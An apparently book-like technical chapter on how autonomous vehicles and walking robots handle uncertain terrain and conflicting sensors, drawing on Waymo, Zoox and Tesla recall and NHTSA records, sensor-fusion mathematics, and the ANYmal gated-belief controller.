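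An ensemble helps identify unfamiliar ground only if its members disagree about it. When Triest and colleagues replaced the neural networks with 16 linear cost functions, changing $\nu$ hardly altered the cost maps, because the linear functions nearly agreed everywhere. Yet the linear ensemble reproduced human routes almost as well as the best neural ensemble, with an average error of 1.85 compared with 1.79. Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in their estimates of uncertainty about the same ground.

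Disagreement among the networks doesn't reveal every gap in their training. A firm field and a bog could have the same height, slope and roughness. If every training drive crossed firm fields, all 16 networks would give the bog a low cost, which would be the right cost for the features they received. Triest and colleagues wanted to supplement the lidar features with camera images, which could distinguish such cases.

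### Two studies of cautious navigation

The Bayesian study by Ellis and colleagues dates from 2021 and took place in a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person steered a robot through an area without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt. The researchers let each terrain's weight be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives $4^3 = 64$ possible rewards, and used the demonstrations to calculate a posterior over them. They then measured the uncertainty of each weight by its entropy $H$, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all four values are equally probable. The robot's final weights followed a simple rule:

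$$w_i = \begin{cases} \text{the lowest allowed value} & \text{if } H(w_i) \geq 1 - \epsilon \\ \mathbb{E}[w_i] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared two versions of this method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which left mud at its starting weight of 0. One version began with a nearly uniform prior and the other with a prior that ranked the terrains in advance. The figures are averages over five runs:

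| Method | Mud weight | Time in mud, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 | Path length, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | −0.687 | 21% / 0% / 0% | 336 / 436 / 455 |
| Informed prior | −1.253 | 6% / 0% / 0% | 343 / 431 / 493 |
| Maximum entropy | 0 | 31% / 17% / 90% | 327 / 267 / 465 |

Both cautious versions avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios. In scenario 2 this made the route more than 60 per cent longer, but in scenario 3 the version with the uniform prior took a slightly shorter route than the version that drove through mud.

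The worst-case part of the rule did not contribute to this success. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it applied only when entropy was at least 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 under one prior and 0.797 under the other. The robot therefore planned with average weights. Since the demonstrations contained no mud, mud's negative average weight came from the prior. The four allowed values average −0.5, and the uniform prior also ruled out equal weights for all three terrains, which lowered mud's average a little further. If the researchers had allowed values from −1 to 2 instead, the same calculation would have given mud a positive weight.

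With a stricter setting of $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the uniform prior, grass and mud would both have received −2, so the robot would have had no reason to prefer familiar grass to unfamiliar mud. The simulator supplied the correct terrain label for every image, so the study tested what a robot should do about mud once it has recognised it. The method can't be applied to ground for which the robot has no label.

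Triest and colleagues tested perception on a real vehicle over a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with slopes and tall grass. A safety driver took over whenever the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint. With a conventional cost map, which treats tall things as obstacles, the driver intervened seven times. With the learned cost maps, the driver intervened four times at $\nu = -0.9$, three times at $\nu = 0$ and four times at $\nu = 0.9$.

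These numbers support learning costs from people, but they don't show that caution helped, since plain averaging did at least as well as the cautious setting. Caution did change the route. At $\nu = 0.9$ the vehicle went round grass about 25 centimetres high and covered 1,592 metres under its own control, compared with 1,498 at $\nu = 0$. At $\nu = -0.9$ it cut through taller patches. The training drives had also included tall grass and steep slopes, so this was a test on difficult ground more than on novel terrain. The planner considered only speeds between 1.5 and 3.5 metres a second, so it could steer round doubtful ground but could not stop in front of it.

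### Detecting a hazard and responding to it

A car on a public road often cannot go around a hazard, so its response matters more. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater but drove on. In its recall filing to NHTSA, Waymo said the defect was that its cars may slow for such water on higher-speed roads but not stop. Slowing gives a car more time to examine the water, but it does little good if the car then drives in, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

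Smoke caused a different failure two months later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, encountered heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid an active fire scene where nobody had yet put out cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, then reversed under a remote operator's guidance. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles because their software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so in this case it is unclear whether the car recognised the smoke at all. The company found no similar events and reported no injuries. The filing leaves the cause blank, as the flood filing does.

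Waymo decided in June to issue a recall over freeway construction zones, which involved failures in both recognition and priorities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed these entries to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. If the priorities were wrong, better recognition alone would not have kept the cars out.

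Construction zones are a familiar part of driving, so this case is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than the flood or the smoke. The remedy is still relevant because it included slowing down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, even if it is not certain. Slowing down suits this hazard better than it suits deep water, since the danger described in the filing comes from driving through the zone at speed.

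*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents after the June software update, between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, none involving collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the last three came after a 6 November update intended to reduce such exposure. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

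### Restricting where a vehicle may operate

When a company can't quickly correct how a car recognises or responds to a hazard, it can keep the car away from it. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed this domain through weather controls and map changes. Zoox likewise strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires before it released new software on 15 July.

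A restriction has the advantage that the car need not recognise the hazard, but someone else must locate it in time. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) describes a Waymo car that met a flooded road in Atlanta in May, after the new restrictions. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan for floods, but the service had not yet issued one for flash flooding. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main.

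Waymo's interim restrictions did not correct the defect in how its cars respond to flooded roads. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September, about five months after the flood. By then it had updated its software to improve flood detection and adjust the cars' navigation, and had made its weather alerts react faster, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It is unclear whether these changes are the final remedy NHTSA required. Waymo still needed restrictions after making them, since it suspended its San Francisco service in the November storm.

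The broadest restriction came in November, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, saying that their repeated entries into active construction zones were an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy at the end of the month. Keeping the cars off freeways removes almost all of the hazard, but it also prevents every freeway trip they would have made safely.

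### The cost of stopping too often

Stopping at every doubtful patch would have kept the San Antonio car out of the water. To see what such a policy costs, let $p$ be the probability that the ground ahead is impassable, $H$ the harm of entering it if it is, and $S$ the cost of stopping. If harmless ground costs nothing to cross, stopping is better on average when

$$p > \frac{S}{H}$$

With $H = 1000$ and $S = 5$ on a quiet street, the car should stop if it estimates the probability of danger at more than 0.5 per cent. On a fast road where a stop might cause a crash, $S$ could be 100, which raises the threshold to 10 per cent. $H$ may also rise with speed, so a single threshold is unlikely to be right for all roads. The flood defect concerned higher-speed roads, but the filing does not show that the software was making this trade-off.

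Detectors also raise many false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 patches of water on a wet day, ten of them impassable, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the dangerous patches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The cars will stop correctly nine times and needlessly about 100 times. A more sensitive detector would catch the tenth dangerous patch but cause more needless stops, all on the same day and many on the same few roads.

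A car that pulls over can end up in a worse place than the one it left. One Atlanta passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her Waymo got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and that a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Stopped cars can also get in the way of emergency crews. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US road-safety official had warned self-driving companies the week before about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders.

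Regulators have treated excessive caution as a safety defect. NHTSA records that Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its software may have wrongly expected collisions and braked too hard, raising the risk of being hit from behind. Waymo had the opposite problem that autumn. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, its cars stopped for school buses but set off again too early because the software gave too much priority to not impeding other vehicles. No collisions followed, but Waymo knew of 12 citations for this in less than two months.

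## Detecting and resolving disagreement between sensors

A car that relies on one kind of sensor has to judge from that sensor's own readings whether to trust them. A second sensor provides a check, but the two will sometimes disagree. Rob could avoid his disputed cell because he had another target within reach. A car in traffic has to respond to a disputed reading, often within a fraction of a second.

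### Averaging two incompatible readings

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the nearest object ahead. Each makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. The first reports 10 m and the second reports 50 m.

The standard way to combine such readings is precision weighting, which gives each reading $x_i$ a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$, so that less noisy sensors count for more:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

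Here the combined estimate is 30 m, with a standard deviation of 0.71 m. The estimate matches neither reading, yet its standard deviation is smaller than either sensor's. The formula for $\hat{\sigma}$ doesn't contain the readings, so readings of 29.9 m and 30.1 m would give the same estimate with the same standard deviation.

Acting on this estimate can be worse than believing either sensor. A car travelling at 45 km/h has to brake at 7.8 m/s² to stop within 10 m, which is close to the limit on a dry road, but at only 2.6 m/s² to stop within 30 m. If it brakes at the lower rate, it hits an object at 10 m at about 37 km/h, and it has braked harder than necessary if the road is clear to 50 m.

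Precision weighting assumes that both sensors are working and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. When this is true, it gives the best available estimate, and the improvement from 1 m to 0.71 m is real. A consistency test checks whether the assumption is believable by comparing the gap between the readings with the gap that ordinary noise would produce:

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} = \frac{40}{1.41} \approx 28$$

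The chance that two working sensors differ by 28 standard deviations is less than one in $10^{170}$, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

Most disagreements are less extreme, and the designer has to choose a threshold. Working sensors differ by more than three standard deviations about once in 370 comparisons. At that threshold, a car that compares its sensors ten times a second would have a false alarm about every 37 seconds. At five standard deviations, it would have one roughly every two days but would miss any conflict smaller than 7 m. The test also can't identify the faulty sensor, and it detects nothing if both sensors make the same mistake.

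### Allowing for a failed sensor

A better model includes the possibility of failure from the start. Suppose that each sensor independently fails with probability $f$, and that a failed sensor gives a random reading between 0 and 100 m. Suppose also that the car considers all distances in that range equally likely before it takes a reading. After readings of 10 m and 50 m, three explanations remain, with relative probabilities

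$$\underbrace{(1-f)}_{\text{only the second failed}} : \underbrace{(1-f)}_{\text{only the first failed}} : \underbrace{f}_{\text{both failed}}$$

If $f$ is 1 per cent, there is a 49.7 per cent chance that the object is near 10 m and the same chance that it is near 50 m. There is also a 0.5 per cent chance that both sensors have failed, in which case the object could be anywhere. The average of this posterior is still about 30 m, but its standard deviation is about 20 m instead of 0.71 m. A planner that receives only the average will make the same mistake as before, so the planner needs both peaks of the posterior.

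More readings of the same kind won't help if the fault persists. The two sensors are rated equally reliable, and the model treats them identically, so no calculation from these two numbers can favour one over the other. The car must instead weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of not stopping. Under the stopping rule in the last section, it should brake when the probability of danger exceeds $S/H$, the first harm divided by the second. With a probability of about one half, it should brake unless a needless stop is more than half as bad as hitting the object. It can brake at once and release the brakes if the next readings show a clear road.

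When two sensors disagree, a difference in their failure rates is a reason to prefer the one that fails less often. If the first sensor fails 1 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the first is right. If fog raises the second sensor's failure rate to 30 per cent, the odds rise to about 42 to 1. The odds therefore depend on the failure rates in present conditions, which may be unlike any in which the designer measured them. A system that learns to combine its sensors end to end has the same problem, because it has to learn these rates from its training data.

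Which sensor to trust also depends on how each one fails. When a laser beam passes through clean glass, the sensor reports the distance to whatever is behind the glass, so it overestimates the distance to the glass itself. In a building with many glass walls, an agent should therefore trust a short sonar reading over a long laser reading, even if the two sensors fail equally often overall.

### Voting among three sensors

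Engineers often add a third sensor and follow the majority. If the third sensor reads 11 m, it agrees with the first to within their normal error. Under the same failure model, the odds are now about 2,000 to 1 that those two are right and the second has failed, because two failed sensors would rarely agree by accident. For numerical readings, a simple way to vote is to take the median, which here is 11 m, whereas the mean would be 24 m.

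The car can also compare the current readings with recent ones. If both sensors measured about 51 m a tenth of a second ago, an object ahead would have to approach at about 400 metres a second to be at 10 m now. The 10 m reading is therefore doubtful, unless something could have pulled in from the side.

Consider the simpler question of whether there is an obstacle close ahead. Suppose that a car faces it a million times, with an obstacle present on 1,000 occasions. Each sensor misses 1 per cent of real obstacles and reports a false one on 0.1 per cent of clear roads, and the errors are independent. The expected results depend on the rule for braking:

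| Rule | Missed obstacles | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 | 999 |
| Two sensors, brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.1 | 1,997 |
| Two sensors, brake only if both do | 20 | 1 |
| Three sensors, follow the majority | 0.3 | 3 |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce false alarms only by increasing missed detections, or the reverse. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote makes it possible to reduce both. But the error rates calculated for voting depend heavily on the sensors failing independently, and they also assume that the sensors are equally good at the task. In fog, two cameras might outvote a radar and report an empty road, although only the radar could detect the stopped lorry ahead.

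The table also shows that when two sensors disagree on the road, only about one case in a hundred involves a real obstacle. The figure was one in two in the earlier example because that model assigned every distance the same probability. On a real road, a clear stretch is far more common than an object 10 m ahead, and the car should take that into account before it brakes hard.

### Estimating error rates without labels

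All these calculations require failure rates as inputs, and a new environment can change those rates. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed that the new rates can be estimated without knowing the right answers if there are three views of the same thing. The views must be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, an error in one does not help predict errors in the others.

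A simplified case shows how this works. Let each sensor answer $+1$ for "obstacle" or $-1$ for "clear", and let sensor $i$ be wrong with probability $e_i$, whichever answer is true. Define $a_i = 1 - 2e_i$, which is 1 for a perfect sensor and 0 for one that guesses. If the errors are independent, the average product of two sensors' answers is

$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

The car can measure this product without any labels, because it depends only on how often the two sensors agree. Three sensors give three such products, enough to solve for the three unknowns:

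$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 agree 86 per cent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 77 per cent, and 2 and 3 agree 74 per cent. The products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so $a_1 = 0.9$ and sensor 1 is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives error rates of 10 per cent for sensor 2 and 20 per cent for sensor 3.

With only two sensors, Rob would have just the first product, 0.72. That value fits error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, in either order, or a perfect first sensor and a second that is wrong 14 per cent of the time. This is another undetermined weight, and Rob could not determine it by collecting more unlabelled readings.

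Steinhardt and Liang's method covers more than two possible answers and several ways of scoring errors. It can estimate a model's error in an environment very different from training, even if a different predictor would work best there. It still needs some outside knowledge. In the simplified case, someone has to know whether the sensors are usually right, because three that are usually wrong produce the same products. If two sensors share their mistakes, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The result is also an average over many readings, so in a single disagreement it can give the odds that each sensor is right but can't identify the faulty one. If sensors 1 and 2 above disagree and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, sensor 1 is right about twice as often as sensor 2.

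### Conflict as a sign of an unsuitable sensor

A sensor can work properly and still be unsuited to the robot's surroundings. Sonar has trouble with smooth walls, which reflect its pulses away, and a laser scanner cannot detect clean glass. In *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency*, Carlson and Murphy (2012) looked for a way to identify such problems in an unknown building, where the robot has no correct map for comparison. They relied on the fact that a point in space cannot be occupied and empty at once.

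Dempster–Shafer theory, the framework they used, lets a reading divide its belief between "occupied", "empty" and "undecided". An ordinary probability of one half can mean either that the robot has no evidence or that it has strong evidence on both sides, and this framework keeps the two apart. For two readings $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the same cell, the conflict is

$$k = m_1(\text{occ})\,m_2(\text{emp}) + m_1(\text{emp})\,m_2(\text{occ}), \qquad \text{Con} = \log\frac{1}{1-k}$$

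If one reading assigns 0.8 to "occupied" and the other assigns 0.7 to "empty", with the rest undecided, then $k = 0.56$ and Con is 0.82 in natural logarithms. If either reading is completely undecided, both measures are zero. Con has no upper limit, and its values add across successive readings.

Carlson and Murphy drove a robot with sonar and laser sensors down three smooth-walled hallways, one of which also had large windows. They made five runs in each hallway and built separate sonar and laser maps, so the conflict in a map came from readings taken by the same type of sensor as the robot moved, not from differences between sonar and laser readings. They compared 11 ways of turning conflict into a warning.

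The best indicator counted sudden jumps in conflict in cells that the robot had already judged occupied or empty. At one setting, it flagged none of the accurate maps and missed 7 per cent of the inaccurate ones. The error rates would probably be higher in a new building, because the researchers tried 355 combinations of indicator and threshold on the same runs and these figures come from one of the best.

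Adding up the conflict did much worse. Across the sonar and laser maps together, the total had a correlation of about −0.47 with the map's actual error, so maps with more conflict tended to be more accurate. In an earlier study with sonar alone, the correlation was 0.92. A measure of conflict that works for one sensor can therefore be misleading when a robot uses it to compare two.

Readings can also conflict when no sensor is wrong. If a person walks through a cell, it reads as occupied and then as empty, and both readings are correct. However, a laser that passes through a clean window every time produces a consistent map that shows open space where there is glass. Removing conflict doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Carlson and Murphy describe earlier work that adjusted a robot's sonar model in response to conflict. The resulting map had fewer contradictions but still did not match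 the building.

### The dispute over car sensors

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its driver-assistance software now relies on cameras. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar. In an August 2025 post, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that the additional sensors make a car less safe, and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), an openly hostile article, quotes the post along with private messages that Musk sent its author in 2021. In those messages, Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. He also wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but claimed that no such radar existed.

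Musk's question is fair. In the example with readings of 10 m and 50 m, equal failure rates leave it unanswered, and a car that averages the two readings would be more dangerous than a car with either sensor alone. Removing a sensor doesn't answer the question either. A car with only the second sensor would read 50 m, assume an error of about 1 m, and drive on. If that sensor fails once in 100 readings, the car gets a wrong distance that often, with no sign of trouble. With both sensors and a threshold of three standard deviations, the car misses a double failure only about once in 120,000 readings, but it has to resolve a disagreement about once in 50.

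Whether a second sensor is worth adding depends on how the system responds when the sensors disagree. In the table of braking rules, adding a second sensor and braking whenever either reports an obstacle prevents about ten misses but causes about 1,000 more needless stops. This change helps only if a miss is more than about 100 times as harmful as a needless stop. A second sensor that reports many false obstacles would raise that figure, so Musk could be right about a car with a poor radar and a crude braking rule.

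In theory, a car with cameras and radar can make decisions at least as good, on average, as it could with cameras alone, provided it knows how often each sensor fails and in what way. It can then ignore the radar whenever the radar's reading isn't worth acting on. This no longer holds when the car is wrong about the failure rates, which is most likely in conditions it has rarely met.

Electrek also quotes AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who replied to Musk that fusion gives a better estimate than any single sensor because every sensor has a margin of error. This argument for precision weighting is correct for noise, but it doesn't cover the failure of a whole sensor, where the same arithmetic leads to 30 m.

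In the same month as Musk's post, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, made a different argument at a conference, calling lidar and radar "an additional safety net." *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Thirumalai showed videos in which lidar had detected people about to step into the road when the cameras had not. In those disagreements, the car was right to act on the sensor that detected something. But videos selected by the company don't show how often lidar detects a person who isn't there.

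According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in August 2026 that the types of sensor complement one another and are "not backups to each other". He accepted that cameras may be enough to match human drivers, but argued that the safety of a camera-only car stops improving too early if the car must be much safer than people. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) also quotes him as saying that more sensors bring "higher complexity".

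Many apparent conflicts between complementary sensors occur because one sensor can't detect what the other can. If a radar detects a lorry in fog and a camera shows only grey, the camera image is almost no evidence that the road is empty. Dempster–Shafer theory treats the camera's belief as mostly uncommitted, so there is little conflict. The two-range example is harder because both sensors are supposed to measure the same distance with the same accuracy. Complementary sensors also provide fewer cross-checks. Lidar can check a camera's estimate of distance, but not the colour of a traffic light.

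Waymo (2026) claims both advantages in a post from the same month, which calls the combined view "rich, redundant" and says the sensors' strengths are complementary. The company says that more than 200 million miles of driving have settled the matter. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), published on 26 August, cites Waymo as saying that visibility was far better in training with all three sensor types than with one or more removed. Such a comparison holds the rest of the system fixed, so it is better evidence than a comparison of two companies' cars. But it measures detection rather than crashes avoided, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer. The flood in San Antonio shows that a car with all three types can detect a hazard and still drive into it.

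### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

A car with only cameras can't check them against another type of sensor, so it has to detect from the images themselves when the cameras have become unreliable. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced software to do this, which the US road-safety regulator calls a degradation detection system. The regulator is now investigating whether the software works.

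NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that could lead it to seek a recall, TTNews reports. The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that a human driver must supervise. It lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

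In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. According to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary stage, Tesla has also publicly claimed to have eliminated the effect of glare by counting photons directly. NHTSA did not know when the update went out or which cars had received it.

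NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how often it is right. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter doesn't describe what the document says about radar.

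One of NHTSA's requests concerns the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. The regulator wants details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections. On the day it sent the letter, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If needless braking does little harm, a car should brake or alert its driver on weaker evidence. But NHTSA's finding may not apply to other cars, since Zoox had to recall its own for braking too hard.

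Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or of an end to the investigation.

### Why the crashes do not settle the dispute

The investigation provides evidence that Tesla's cameras can fail in ordinary conditions without timely warning. It doesn't show that a car with more types of sensor would have avoided these crashes, or that such cars are safer overall. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how far the cars drove on FSD in glare, dust and fog. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so even the number of crashes is uncertain.

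Waymo's record doesn't provide a comparable figure. Its cars drive without a human at the wheel in selected areas and under weather restrictions, while FSD leaves the driver responsible and operates on a much wider range of roads. A crash in a Tesla can result from a failure of the cameras or the warning, or from the driver's inattention. Thirumalai himself told Mathews that nobody can statistically compare Waymo's system with another because there are no comparable safety metrics. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of "dangerous gaps" in its collection of safety data on such vehicles.

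The alleged defect is also limited to the software that should notice when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver in time, and doesn't extend to the choice of sensors. A camera-only car could handle this well, for example by slowing down as soon as the image loses contrast, while averaging the readings from three types of sensor could make a car handle it badly.

Tesla may hold better evidence than either company has published. NHTSA has asked Tesla for tests in poor visibility from before and after the change to cameras alone, along with any comparisons of performance between configurations. Such tests would compare cars from one manufacturer with and without radar. The results would still depend on how Tesla combined the readings and on the radar it used at the time, which Musk complained in 2021 wasn't good enough.

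## Learning when to discount a sensor: walking robots

Most of the calculations in the last section need failure rates, which someone has to supply or estimate. Another approach is to simulate sensor failures and train a neural network to discount the sensor when it fails. Legged robots are a good test because they can check their camera readings by stepping on the ground.

### Seeing the ground and feeling it

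Exteroception is sensing the surroundings from a distance, for example with a depth camera or lidar. Proprioception is sensing the body's own motion and its contact with the ground. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) lists as proprioceptive sensors joint encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and inertial units, which measure how the body rotates and accelerates. Exteroception lets a robot lift its leg before it reaches a step, while a robot using only proprioception finds the step by hitting it. However, proprioception still works in darkness or fog.

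A walking robot's depth readings conflict with what it feels through its legs where the ground looks different from how it behaves underfoot. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, describe several cases they encountered with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its software turns depth readings into an elevation map with one height for each patch of ground. In deep snow, the map shows the top of the snow while the feet sink below it. The map can't distinguish soft plants from solid ground, so tall grass looks like an obstacle. A reflective metal floor appeared as a trench. Snow can also leave the map empty, because it reflects so much light and has so little texture that stereo cameras can't measure its distance.

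*CART* (2026), a study of terrain adaptation, distinguishes missing exteroception, such as the empty map, from misleading exteroception, such as the false trench. Misleading readings are harder to discount because each would be correct on some terrain. As with Rob's disputed cell, the error is detectable only by comparing the reading with another sensor's.

### The 2022 ANYmal controller

Before this work, the most robust walking controllers did not use vision, which made them slow. Miki and colleagues wanted a controller that would use the map when it was good and fall back on proprioception otherwise. They trained it in simulation in two stages.

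In the first stage, reinforcement learning produced a teacher, a network that receives the exact height of the terrain, the friction under each foot, the contact forces and any pushes on the body. Researchers call this privileged information, because the real robot won't have it. In the second stage, a student network learned to copy the teacher's actions from proprioception and a corrupted version of the heights, sampled at 52 points around each foot. The corruption came in three conditions:

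- In 60 per cent of cases, the heights had the ordinary noise of a working map.
- In 30 per cent, they had large offsets, as when the map has drifted or the ground gives way.
- In 10 per cent, the noise was so large that the heights contained no usable information.

The researchers also shifted the heights of patches of terrain to imitate the edge of a snowfield or a stand of plants. On the real robot, the software fills gaps in the map with random heights, so covering the sensors produces something like the third condition.

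The designers added this corruption only to the map, so in training a large disagreement between the map and the feet nearly always meant that the map was wrong. The student could learn to discount the map in such cases because the designers had already decided which sensor would fail.

### The belief and the gate

One reading is rarely enough to judge a map, so the student has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs, $h_t$, from each step to the next. Let $p_t$ be the proprioceptive readings and $e_t$ the features that a small network extracts from the corrupted heights. The student calculates

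$$b'_t,\; h_{t+1} = \text{RNN}(p_t, e_t, h_t)$$
$$\alpha_t = \sigma(g_a(b'_t))$$
$$b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot e_t$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list $\alpha_t$ is the gate. It has 96 entries, one for each map feature. Where $g_a$ gives 3, about 95 per cent of the feature passes through, and where it gives −3, about 5 per cent. The result, $b_t$, is the belief, from which the student chooses its action together with $p_t$. Even a closed gate does not exclude the map completely, because the recurrent network has also read $e_t$.

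Training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert a^{\text{student}} - a^{\text{teacher}} \rVert^2}_{\text{imitation}} + 0.5\,\underbrace{\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

Here $s$ is the exact terrain and the other privileged information, and $\hat{s}$ is what a decoder reconstructs from the belief. The gate learns indirectly, without labels marking maps as good or bad, because letting bad heights through tends to increase both errors.

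The gate mattered most when the map was good. Miki and colleagues trained another student without it and measured how far each student's actions were from the teacher's. On ordinary stairs with little noise, the average difference was 0.85 with the gate and 0.96 without. With heavy noise, the figures were 1.39 and 1.44, and on a grid of uneven steps they were almost identical, at 2.22 and 2.21. Most of the student's tolerance of unreliable maps must therefore have come from something else. Memory is one likely source, since students without a recurrent network failed to reconstruct the privileged information.

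### Tests on the real robot

The decoder also let the researchers see what terrain height the controller had inferred. In one test, the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid but could not support its foot. The inferred height matched the map until the foot sank, then dropped and stayed low after the foot left the foam. A clear acrylic step caused the opposite error. The robot walked as if on flat ground until it touched the step, and then the inferred height rose.

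When the researchers covered the sensors, the robot hit the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. On a raised, slippery platform, the robot's feet slid, and the resulting error in its position estimate distorted its map. The controller detected the low friction, stepped faster and relied on proprioception until the map stabilized.

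The new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the baseline, an earlier controller without vision, began to fail often at 20 cm. On flat ground, the new controller walked at 1.2 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for the baseline, and turned five times as fast. The two controllers also differ in their training, so vision may not account for the whole gain.

The robot also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 m of ascent in 78 minutes, two minutes more than a hiking planner suggests for people. It did not fall, and stopped only for a detached shoe and new batteries. This is good evidence that the robot is reliable on mixed natural ground, but weaker evidence that it can handle conflicts between its sensors, because the paper doesn't report how often the map was misleading during the hike.

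Other robots have since used this design. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei, 2023) applies the same belief encoder to a simulated two-legged robot, and *ReGATE* (2026) uses gated vision for humanoid robots that handle objects.

### Errors that contact reveals too late

The robot can correct its belief through contact only after its foot has landed. On foam or an unseen stair, the delay makes it stumble. At a cliff, its sensors can't detect the ground beyond the edge, and Miki and colleagues concede that the controller acts as if the surface continues, so the robot might step off and fall. Similarly, Rob could accurately identify lava by touching it, but he would not survive.

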